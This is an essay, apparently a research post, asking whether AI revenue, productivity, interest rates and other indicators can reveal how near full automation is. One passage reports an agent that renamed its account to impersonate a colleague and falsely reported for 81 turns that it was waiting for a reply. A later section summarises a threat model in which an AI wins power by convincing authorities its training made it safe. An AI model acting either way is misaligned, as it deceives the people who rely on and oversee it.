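Most of the remaining delays come from needing permission to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that improving a model cannot get it a medical licence. Governments might even respond to very capable AI by adding restrictions, especially if voters fear for their jobs.

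However, regulation does not protect every job. Suppose the law kept AI out of half of all remote work for decades. If AI could do the other half and sellers collected a tenth of the wages for that work, they would still earn about $1 trillion a year, five times what customers now pay for AI. Regulation could delay full use of AI for a long time, but it could not by itself keep revenue as low as it is today.

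## Could AI be close to full automation while the economy shows little?

Where there is evidence, slow adoption seems to delay AI revenue by months, or perhaps a year or two. A forecaster who expects full automation soon therefore needs another reason why AI would earn little until shortly before it can do nearly everything. One possible reason is that automating most of a job may be worth little until AI can do the rest. Another is that AI could take over AI research before other work and then improve very quickly. AI companies could also have AI capabilities that they do not sell.

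### The part that people still do

In what economists now call weak-link production, the slowest or least reliable step limits the whole process, so automating the other steps helps only so much. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of this kind of production after the O-ring, the seal whose defect led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

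If people must still work a share *s* of the hours that each unit of output used to take, output per worker can rise to at most 1/*s* times its original level. At the bookkeeping firm, a tax return takes two hours.

| Share of the hours that people still do | Human time per tax return | Highest possible output per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 hours | 1× |
| 50% | 1 hour | 2× |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 10× |
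| 1% | 72 seconds | 100× |

Most of the gain in output per worker comes near the end of automation. Automating the first half of the hours doubles output per worker. Cutting the hours people still work from 10% to 1% of the original total adds ninety times as much output as that doubling did, although it removes only 9% of the original hours. If AI took over another 5% of the original hours every year, output per worker would grow by 5% in the first year, 11% in the eleventh and 100% in the nineteenth.

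But even 5% is more than twice the current growth rate of US productivity, and AI that did half of all work could double output per worker. US output per hour has recently grown by 2.2% a year, so it has risen by less than 10% since ChatGPT's release, from all causes combined. AI could approach full automation without a visible economic effect only if many tasks were automated within the same year or two, or if people spent most of the time they saved checking its work.

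*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers a case in which AI becomes able to do many tasks at around the same time. If the share of an industry's tasks that AI cannot do halves every six months, the share it can do rises from 50% to 97% in two years. The limit on output per worker then rises from 2 to 32 times the original output. The essay calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores the time firms take to adopt AI.

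No past automation has happened that fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that people's share of tasks in US private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about one halving every forty years. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in each year. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) predicts that automation will slow near the end. In its model, AI improves by learning from data, and each halving of people's share takes longer than the one before.

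Weak links also limit what AI can do for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti asked what would happen if AI did a fixed part of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed:

output = old output × (1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP automated))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

In one model, cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, the preferred value, automating all of that work would raise GDP by a little under 20%. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

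The smallest of these gains, spread over five years, would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out anything displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If they and their equipment moved into the remaining work and were just as productive there, that work would expand by half, and GDP would rise by almost 80% even at 0.3. Many office workers would be less productive in jobs such as electrical work, so the true figure is probably between the two. Automating remote work would therefore show up in the statistics, though weak links could make the effect look modest.

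Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. For 75 years, growth looks the same whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3% of the tasks. Growth figures may therefore not show for a long time whether the last tasks will ever be automated. In a faster version, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth starts above 4%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive before 2060. Neither version resembles an economy that is close to full automation and still growing at 2%.

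### Twenty steps in a row

Reliability gives a better reason to expect a sudden jump. If an AI gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the result, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Raising *p* from 95% to 99% therefore raises its success rate on a 20-step job from 36% to 82%.

The effect on costs is even steeper for the bookkeeping firm. If a tax return has twenty steps, and the firm checks every return and redoes the failures itself, the share of time it saves is again the success rate minus 25 percentage points. The AI is worth at most that share of the firm's $600,000 wage bill.

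| Steps the AI gets right | Returns without an error | Bookkeepers' time saved | Output per bookkeeper | Most the firm would pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | None | 1× | $0 |
| 95% | 36% | 11% | 1.1× | $65,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 57% | 2.3× | $340,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 73% | 3.7× | $440,000 |

If an AI's success rate on each step of a task rises from 90% to 95%, its error rate halves, but a firm using it barely notices. A further rise to 99% makes the AI five times as valuable. AI sales could therefore stay low while the technology steadily improves, then rise abruptly.

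Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A person checks only the last step in a chain of AI steps, so the check takes about the same time however long the chain is. Long chains save the most human time, but they need reliable AI. As AI improves, little may therefore change until it crosses a threshold, and then firms reorganise quickly. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, also find that firms should automate several tasks at once, even when machines improve gradually. In their model, workers put the time they save into their remaining tasks and do those better, so automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others.

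Some data on current AI use fit the theory. Demirer and his co-authors found that AI tends to do several consecutive steps of a process rather than scattered ones. Firms are also more likely to give AI a step if AI does the neighbouring steps. But this does not show that many firms will cross the threshold at the same time, because a job with five steps that are easy to check crosses it long before one with two hundred steps that are hard to check. Across thousands of occupations, many separate jumps would add up to a fairly smooth rise.

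Automation could jump across the whole economy only if one missing ability is holding back many jobs at once. Noticing one's own mistakes is a plausible candidate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

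They then had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs. The error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents came across evidence against the mistaken belief before they failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI that learned to use such evidence might improve at many kinds of work at about the same time. One new model recently doubled the best score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that something like this can happen.

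The formula *p*ⁿ is only a baseline, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the AI never recovers from one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 5% of steps are wrong, but the errors cluster, so roughly 53% of twenty-step runs contain none, compared with 37% if the same number of errors were spread randomly. Across all the kinds of work tested, agents still solved the task in about 30% of the runs with a mistake. Long jobs are therefore somewhat easier than the formula implies, and the jump in value is less steep.

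Human checking could hide progress for longer. As long as the firm's bookkeepers spend half an hour checking each return, output per bookkeeper cannot rise more than fourfold, however good the AI becomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to surface. But it also predicts that competition will push firms to use unchecked work, in which case the gains would appear in output sooner, along with undetected errors.

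### AI research first

AI companies could automate their own research before AI can edit videos or run a bookkeeping firm. If the software feedback loop of AI improving AI then ran fast enough, AI could go from doing research to doing almost any job within a year or two, and the wider economic effects would follow.

The loop could start without large sales. A hypothetical laboratory with 5,000 researchers at $1 million each per year spends $5 billion a year on them. That is 0.025% of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold, so even automating all their jobs would make no difference to an extrapolation of revenue. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns about 0.5% of the threshold around the time AI takes over its research.

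Erdil doubts the loop because he thinks that research is as messy as other remote work and that its experiments need computing power and data. He adds that many important improvements to algorithms seem to work only at a large scale, so researchers cannot discover them on small models.

In April 2025 he estimated about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration within the next decade, meaning that algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He thought such an acceleration was about as likely as not if his arguments were wrong, which implies that he was about 80% confident in those arguments.

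Erdil's point about experiments is another case of the 1/*s* limit. If a research project spends a third of its time waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, even an infinitely fast AI researcher could make the project at most three times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting must take up no more than a tenth of the original time, unless the AI can learn as much from far fewer experiments.

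*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make their work perhaps five times faster. If that guess is right, and doubling both research effort and computing power would double the speed, then a tenfold speed-up without more computing power would take about 2,000 times as much research effort. AI might one day supply that much, but the calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, and Erdil doubts that it can.

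AI systems doing research would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The same essay concludes that a company should run no copies of such a system unless their ideas are better than those of its best people. This seems too strong, because researchers at OpenAI already use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and evidently consider them worth the computing power.

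The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast.

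This estimate is very uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration on its main measure fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no clear bottleneck in METR's findings and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But a twofold speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one Erdil had in mind, and Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, which AI does best.

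AI does much worse at research that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's own figures are also mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone did less well, completing 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) and failing 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

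In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that METR's benchmark overestimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's models and 41 for Google's.

Erdil was therefore right that research is messy, but his claim that it is no easier to automate than other remote work now looks weaker. AI seems to have nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, while executives elsewhere report productivity gains of a percent or two at most. Part of that difference must be because an AI company uses its own product more eagerly, and faster progress on benchmarks is not the same as more output per researcher. But the difference is large, and we would expect it if AI research were being automated before other remote work.

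If the loop is possible, low revenue is almost no evidence about when it will start, because revenue would be small whether or not the loop was a year away.

### Abilities that companies do not sell

Even a highly capable model can earn nothing if its maker keeps it for internal use, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the same report that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement left out some uncertainty, but it did not conceal a far more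 powerful system.

Secrecy is also expensive. If a company had AI that could do a tenth of the world's remote work, and could collect a tenth of the wages for that work, keeping the AI off the market would cost it $200 billion a year, about as much as customers now pay the whole industry. Several competitors are usually only months behind, so if one company alone held back such an AI, another would soon sell one. Governments might be able to keep it off the market longer. Kokotajlo once imagined a kind of cold war in which superpowers do this with most of the best AI research.

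AI could also be capable but too expensive for most buyers. Kokotajlo gave the example of a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A firm that pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour would not buy it. If the AI's price fell tenfold a year, it would match the bookkeeper's after about two and a half years. If the price fell as fast as it did for GPT-4's abilities, this would take less than two years.

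An AI company might find such a system worth using much earlier, since a better algorithm can be worth billions of dollars. According to Udinmwen, some researchers' coding agents already cost as much as $23,000 a day. High cost could therefore keep full automation out of revenue figures for a couple of years, and the system's first important use would probably be AI research.

### Danger before growth

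In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo wrote that people worried about AI should ask when they will lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He argued that this "point of no return" could easily come before world economic growth speeds up.

He reasoned that economic growth and loss of control would both result from what AI can do, but may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. AI can speed up the world economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies build factories, test products and overcome regulation. But a single AI costing a million dollars a day might be enough to take power if it were good at politics or war. An AI with harmful goals might not even need to govern, because it could win by persuading the authorities that its training had made it safe and then gaining strength unopposed. People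 could also use a less independent AI to seize power themselves.

His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But world economic growth was still close to its ancient trend, and it sped up markedly only around 1850. Someone watching world output for signs of upheaval would have noticed nothing until long after other peoples had lost control of their future. Individual conquests could also be very quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

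Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this comparison, because other historical cases probably fit AI at least as well. He was also unsure what in colonial history would correspond to an AI that escapes its makers' control. The cases also differ in that European expansion took about two centuries, and diseases that the Europeans carried helped them greatly in the Americas. The example shows that power can change hands without a rise in world growth, but not how likely this is with AI.

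Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could put each generation of AI to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo took the objections seriously but wrote in a later review of his essay that they had not significantly changed his position. He thought most of the risk came from cases in which control is lost before growth speeds up.

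The disagreement depends partly on how long AI companies take to go from useful systems to dangerous ones. Five years would give firms time to earn a lot from the useful systems. If a software feedback loop shortens the gap to a few months, firms would not have that time, and even quick adoption would not produce much growth before the dangerous systems arrive.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. His example is a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If a system has twenty defences and each holds 99% of the time, at least one fails 18% of the time, and one failure can be enough for the attacker. An attack also has steps that can go wrong, but the attacker can often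 try again and does not need an AI that can do a person's whole job.

Full automation and serious danger could therefore arrive at different times, and revenue is evidence mainly about when full automation will arrive. Danger could also come later, if people kept control of the machines that did all the work.

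## Which economic indicators could tell the competing views apart?

A measurement can help settle the dispute only if the rival views predict different values for it. Most of the disagreement is between four views:

- *Far*: AI keeps improving, but full automation is still decades away.
- *Slow*: AI can do most remote work, or will within about three years, but firms will take many years to hand the work over.
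- *Sudden*: AI will gain that ability within a few years, and the economy will show little sign of it until shortly before.
- *Plateau*: AI is useful but will soon stop improving much, and its effects will level off once firms have adopted what it can do.

Few forecasters fit one of these exactly. Narayanan, for example, expects slow adoption but also doubts that AI is close to doing all work.

The table gives each view's predictions for roughly the next three years. An indicator is leading if it should change before national productivity does, and lagging if it should change at the same time or later.

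| Indicator | Far | Slow | Sudden | Plateau | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue growth once a company passes $100 billion a year | Slows gradually | Stays high for years | Slows gradually, then jumps | Slows sharply | Leads a little |
| Revenue per unit of computing | Flat | Flat or rising slowly | Flat, then rises several-fold | Flat or falling | Alike in every view until late |
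| Price of AI work relative to the wage it replaces | Low for single tasks; nobody sells whole jobs | Low for whole jobs, with few buyers | Low for single tasks, then for whole jobs | Low for single tasks only | Leads, if measured for whole jobs |
| Staff per unit of output in new firms | Slightly below older firms | Far below older firms | Slightly below, then far below | Slightly below older firms | Leads |
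| Hiring in the most exposed occupations | Weak for beginners | Weak for beginners, later for everyone | Weak for beginners, then collapses | Weak for beginners, then steadies | Alike at first, then lags |
| Total factor productivity in software | Grows somewhat faster | Grows much faster | Grows somewhat faster, then jumps | Rises once, then grows at its old rate | Lags |
| Spread of gains across industries | Uneven for decades | Evens out over many years | Uneven, then even within a year or two | Stays uneven | Lags |

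An AI company with less than $100 billion a year in revenue can grow quickly by selling mainly to programmers. If its revenue doubled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $800 billion in three years, which is more than Walmart's annual revenue and more than one profession is likely to pay. Continued doubling would count against the plateau view. It would do less to distinguish among the other three views, because revenue can grow for years either as AI improves or as firms catch up with what it can already do. Anthropic is close enough to $100 billion for this test to begin within months. The leading companies' combined revenue would be a better measure, because it wouldn't count customers switching between them as growth.

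Revenue per unit of computing has changed little in years, and proponents of every view expect that to continue for now. A large rise would suggest that AI had started doing much more valuable work, but a chip shortage could also cause one.

The price of AI work helps tell the views apart only for whole jobs, since proponents of every view expect AI to fill in a form for a tiny fraction of what a person would charge. A better test is whether anyone offers to take over all of a firm's bookkeeping, including phoning clients and providing compensation for mistakes. If several sellers offered this for a tenth of the bookkeepers' wages and few firms accepted, slow adoption would be the obvious explanation. If nobody offers it, AI probably can't do the job yet, because anyone who could do it profitably would have good reason to try.

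Weak hiring of beginners does little to distinguish the views, because even AI that does only simple tasks could cause it. A lasting fall in employment of experienced workers in the same occupations would be more informative, as long as the rest of the economy was not in recession.

Software firms adopt AI fastest, so their productivity should rise first. But productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. For example, firms that kept spare staff through a downturn raise output per hour by letting them go, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Through 2025, US labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew about as fast as before. New technology could explain this, but capital also grew more slowly, which is odd if firms were replacing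 people with machines.

### An update on two observations

Suppose someone gives each of the four views a 25% chance. At the end of 2028, they learn that customers still pay less than $2 trillion a year for AI, and that firms founded since 2026 in fields such as bookkeeping, translation and market research employ almost as many people per unit of output as older firms do. The probabilities below are illustrative.

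| View | Starting probability | Chance of revenue below $2 trillion | After learning the revenue | Chance of ordinary staffing in new firms | After learning both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 25% | 95% | 27% | 90% | 34% |
| Slow | 25% | 85% | 24% | 20% | 7% |
| Sudden | 25% | 75% | 21% | 80% | 24% |
| Plateau | 25% | 98% | 28% | 90% | 35% |

Each step multiplies a view's probability by how likely the outcome was under that view, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Low revenue changes the probabilities very little, because it is only 1.1 times as likely on the far view as on the slow one (0.95 ÷ 0.85). Ordinary staffing at new firms is 4.5 times as likely on the far view (0.90 ÷ 0.20), because new firms avoid most of the obstacles that delay adoption in older ones. If new firms had needed far fewer people, the slow view's probability would have risen from 24% to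 66%.

Someone who holds the slow view might object that 20% is too low, since new firms also face some delays and perhaps most would still hire normally. Raising the figure to 60% cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.5. The objection is weaker in fields with few barriers to new firms, such as translation.

Any measure of output per worker has to count contractors. If an established bookkeeping firm has ten people preparing 10,000 tax returns a year, a new firm that uses AI to prepare as many with only its two founders looks five times as efficient. That advantage disappears if the new firm also pays eight contractors abroad to correct the AI's work.

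In the example, even a good count would not help distinguish the far view from the plateau view, because both predict ordinary staffing. It would also leave the sudden view with a probability of about one in four, because under that view new firms would hire normally until AI could replace their staff.

### Indicators that would miss a sudden arrival

If AI became able to do most remote work in January, and firms began handing over jobs to it in the spring, official productivity figures might not show the change until the autumn. One high figure would convince few people, because quarterly productivity growth varies widely. Payroll figures come out monthly, but they could lag too, because firms may keep their staff until they trust the AI. It might take a year for several indicators to show the change, and in the fastest scenarios AI would have improved enormously by then.

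Hiring, software productivity and the spread of gains across industries can't reveal a sudden arrival of full automation in time. Staffing at new firms can't either, because founders need months to set up a business and find clients. Revenue figures appear sooner, but a company that used its best AI only for its own research would have no extra revenue to report.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the main growth models and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. Both changes would eventually show up in the statistics, but only after the automation had happened. People who want a warning need to watch AI's abilities and the speed of research inside AI companies, or find a forward-looking economic measure.

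### Interest rates

Financial prices reflect expectations about the future, because investors can trade today on what they expect in ten years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expectations of advanced AI should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they would see no point in saving.

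In the simplest version of their model,

real interest rate = time preference + growth ÷ substitution elasticity.

Time preference is the extra return people want for waiting even if their incomes stay the same. The elasticity here measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and differs from the elasticity between tasks in earlier formulas. With a time preference of 1% and an elasticity of 1, the real interest rate is 2% if growth is 1% a year and 31% if growth is 30%.

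Investors are never certain, however, and a modest chance of explosive growth has a much smaller effect. Take a bond that makes a single payment in ten years, and suppose growth is 1% for the first five years and might then jump to 30%. The same values of time preference and elasticity give these yields:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | Ten-year real yield |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
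| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth within ten years could raise the yield on a ten-year bond by only about one percentage point, however fast growth became, because there would still be a 90% chance that the payment would be worth as much as before. Normal interest rates are therefore evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth in that period, but little evidence that they rule it out. Investors could also be wrong.

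Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts covering 89 countries. Countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates, and high ten-year rates tended to come before faster growth. But all of this evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, far below 30% a year.

They also describe cases where the link does not hold. If growth might turn out very high or very low, cautious people save more, which pushes rates down. If people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours', growth that enriched everyone equally would not change how much they saved. New goods could also keep extra money valuable to people who were already rich, as in Philip Trammell's argument about GDP.

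Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, raises a more serious objection. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from his model, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as company shares. Those who live on wages expect to become poorer and put more of their savings into safe bonds, which drives rates down. If he is right, interest rates could be low even when investors expect AI to do most work.

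In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for investors' reactions to AI news in US government bond yields. They followed yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

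They then split the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Only the first group showed a statistically significant fall in yields. Bond traders therefore seem to have reacted to faster-than-expected AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' basic model predicts.

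If the fall reflected lower growth expectations, the average release cut expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such cuts add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe unless other news raised expectations in between. Investors may instead have come to see an extreme outcome as less likely. In an earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi showed that bond prices cannot distinguish "doom" from "bliss", because money would be useless to people who were dead or already had everything they wanted. Maresca's explanation, in which wage earners move into safe bonds, requires neither change in belief.

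The effect is uncertain. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Once these releases are included, the cumulative effect of AI releases on yields is hard to distinguish from zero.

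Interest rates therefore can't yet separate the four views. A rise in the ten-year real rate to 7% would deserve serious attention, but investors might demand that rate because of government debt. Heavy borrowing to build data centres would also push rates up, whether or not the AI in them proved useful. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in rates, more than two years after Halperin and his co-authors proposed the test.

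### Share prices and investment

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. To see how little this need mean for timelines, consider a simple formula for the price of a company whose profits grow at a steady rate and go to its shareholders:

price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (required return − profit growth).

The price investors pay for a company can fall even if they haven't changed their minds about what AI will be able to do. If they require a return of 8% and expect profits to grow by 5% a year, they pay 33 times yearly profit. If they start requiring 9%, perhaps because they worry about the company's debts, they pay only 25 times yearly profit, which is a quarter less.

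Investors might also expect more competition between AI companies, in which case AI could do all remote work on schedule while its sellers made little profit. The fall followed a quarter in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by nearly half, so shrinking sales did not cause it. It suggests that investors became less confident of very large profits from AI. That is slight evidence against the slow and sudden views, which both allow such profits within a decade or so.

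Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are a worse guide than interest rates. Fast growth raises future profits, but it also raises the return investors require. With a time preference of 1% and an elasticity of 0.5, investors require a return of 5% when growth is 2% a year and 21% when it is 10%. By the formula above, shares in a company whose profits grow as fast as the economy would fall from 33 to 9 times yearly profit. With an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out.

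People may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, wondered whether AI would replace his entire job within six years. He reasoned that if it did, technology shares would probably rise and offset part of his loss. Buyers like him will pay more for the shares than expected profits alone would justify. A fall in price could then mean that they had become less worried about their jobs.

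Companies' investment plans are another forward-looking measure. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025, and the companies' plans imply about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, equivalent to 3.4% of US GDP.

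In their model, productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this spending just to break even. That increase alone adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and if further jumps of the same size follow, the gain reaches as much as 58 points. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because uncertainty about the future makes people want safe assets. This is another reason to expect the interest-rate test to be of little use.

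The calculation shows what the investment requires, which managers may have misjudged. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the late 1990s, and their spending peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Spending on AI is larger, which makes a mistake more expensive but no less likely. If companies cut their investment plans for 2027 or 2028 while they could still borrow cheaply, that would support the plateau view. Cuts that followed a rise in borrowing costs would be much weaker evidence for it.

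### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus proposed a set of indicators long before the current boom. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. If it is approaching, he argued, six things should be true:

1. Capital can easily replace labour.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
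3. Capital receives a rising share of income.
4. Capital is growing faster than output, at an accelerating rate.
5. Computers and software make up a rising share of all capital.
6. Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

Nordhaus's model assumes that technology improves the productivity of capital by 10% a year and that information capital can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. The economist Robin Hanson explained in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus found weak support for only two of the six predictions he tested: capital's share of income is rising, and so is the share of capital made up of computers and software. He calculated that capital's share of income would reach 80% only around 2100 if it kept rising at its recent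 pace. Growth in his model passes 20% a year at about that level.

The date deserves little weight because it comes from extending a slow trend in a straight line, and most of the rise in capital's share may come near the end of automation.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates these tests every month. It keeps the indicators for productivity, capital's share of income and information capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Companies may build a lot of equipment before it raises output, but productive machines would eventually lower the ratio. It also drops the other two indicators, which are too hard to measure regularly. The Lab adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and the share of spending on particular products that ultimately goes to the owners of capital, for a total of twelve indicators.

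To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020 and simulate how far the indicator might have moved by chance from its 2010 level. A value higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and a value higher than 95% of them counts as strong evidence.

| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
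| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; both measures of productivity growth; both measures of capital's share in particular products; total energy use |
| Evidence against | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." Six of its twelve indicators scored above the 80% line, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But several of them measure nearly the same thing, so the excess is weaker evidence than it looks. Both indicators with strong evidence have been rising for decades. Because the Lab compares them with their 2010 level, an old trend can eventually get the top grade without speeding up. The grades can also change easily. A month earlier, the Lab had rated real interest rates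 neutral.

Productivity growth is the better indicator because any kind of rapid automation would have to raise it. In 2026 it remains near its recent level, which is consistent with all four views. If it were still near that level in 2030, that would fit the slow and sudden views less well.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues give more specific benchmarks in three scenarios written for the Anthropic Institute. All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026, in which AI helps with or performs 1.4% of the economy's tasks. They then differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces people rather than assisting them.

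| United States at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
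| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that the muted labour market so far fits both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. Unemployment is an especially poor way to tell their modest and substantial scenarios apart, because the rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points in 2030, which is less than the change in an ordinary recession or recovery.

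An accurate survey of the share of tasks done with AI could distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one two years before the 2030 figures are available. Korinek and colleagues assume that this share reaches about 2% by the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 4% in the middle one and 7% in the extreme one. The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces people in the tasks it does, which is assumed to be 90% of the time in the extreme scenario and 50% in the modest one.

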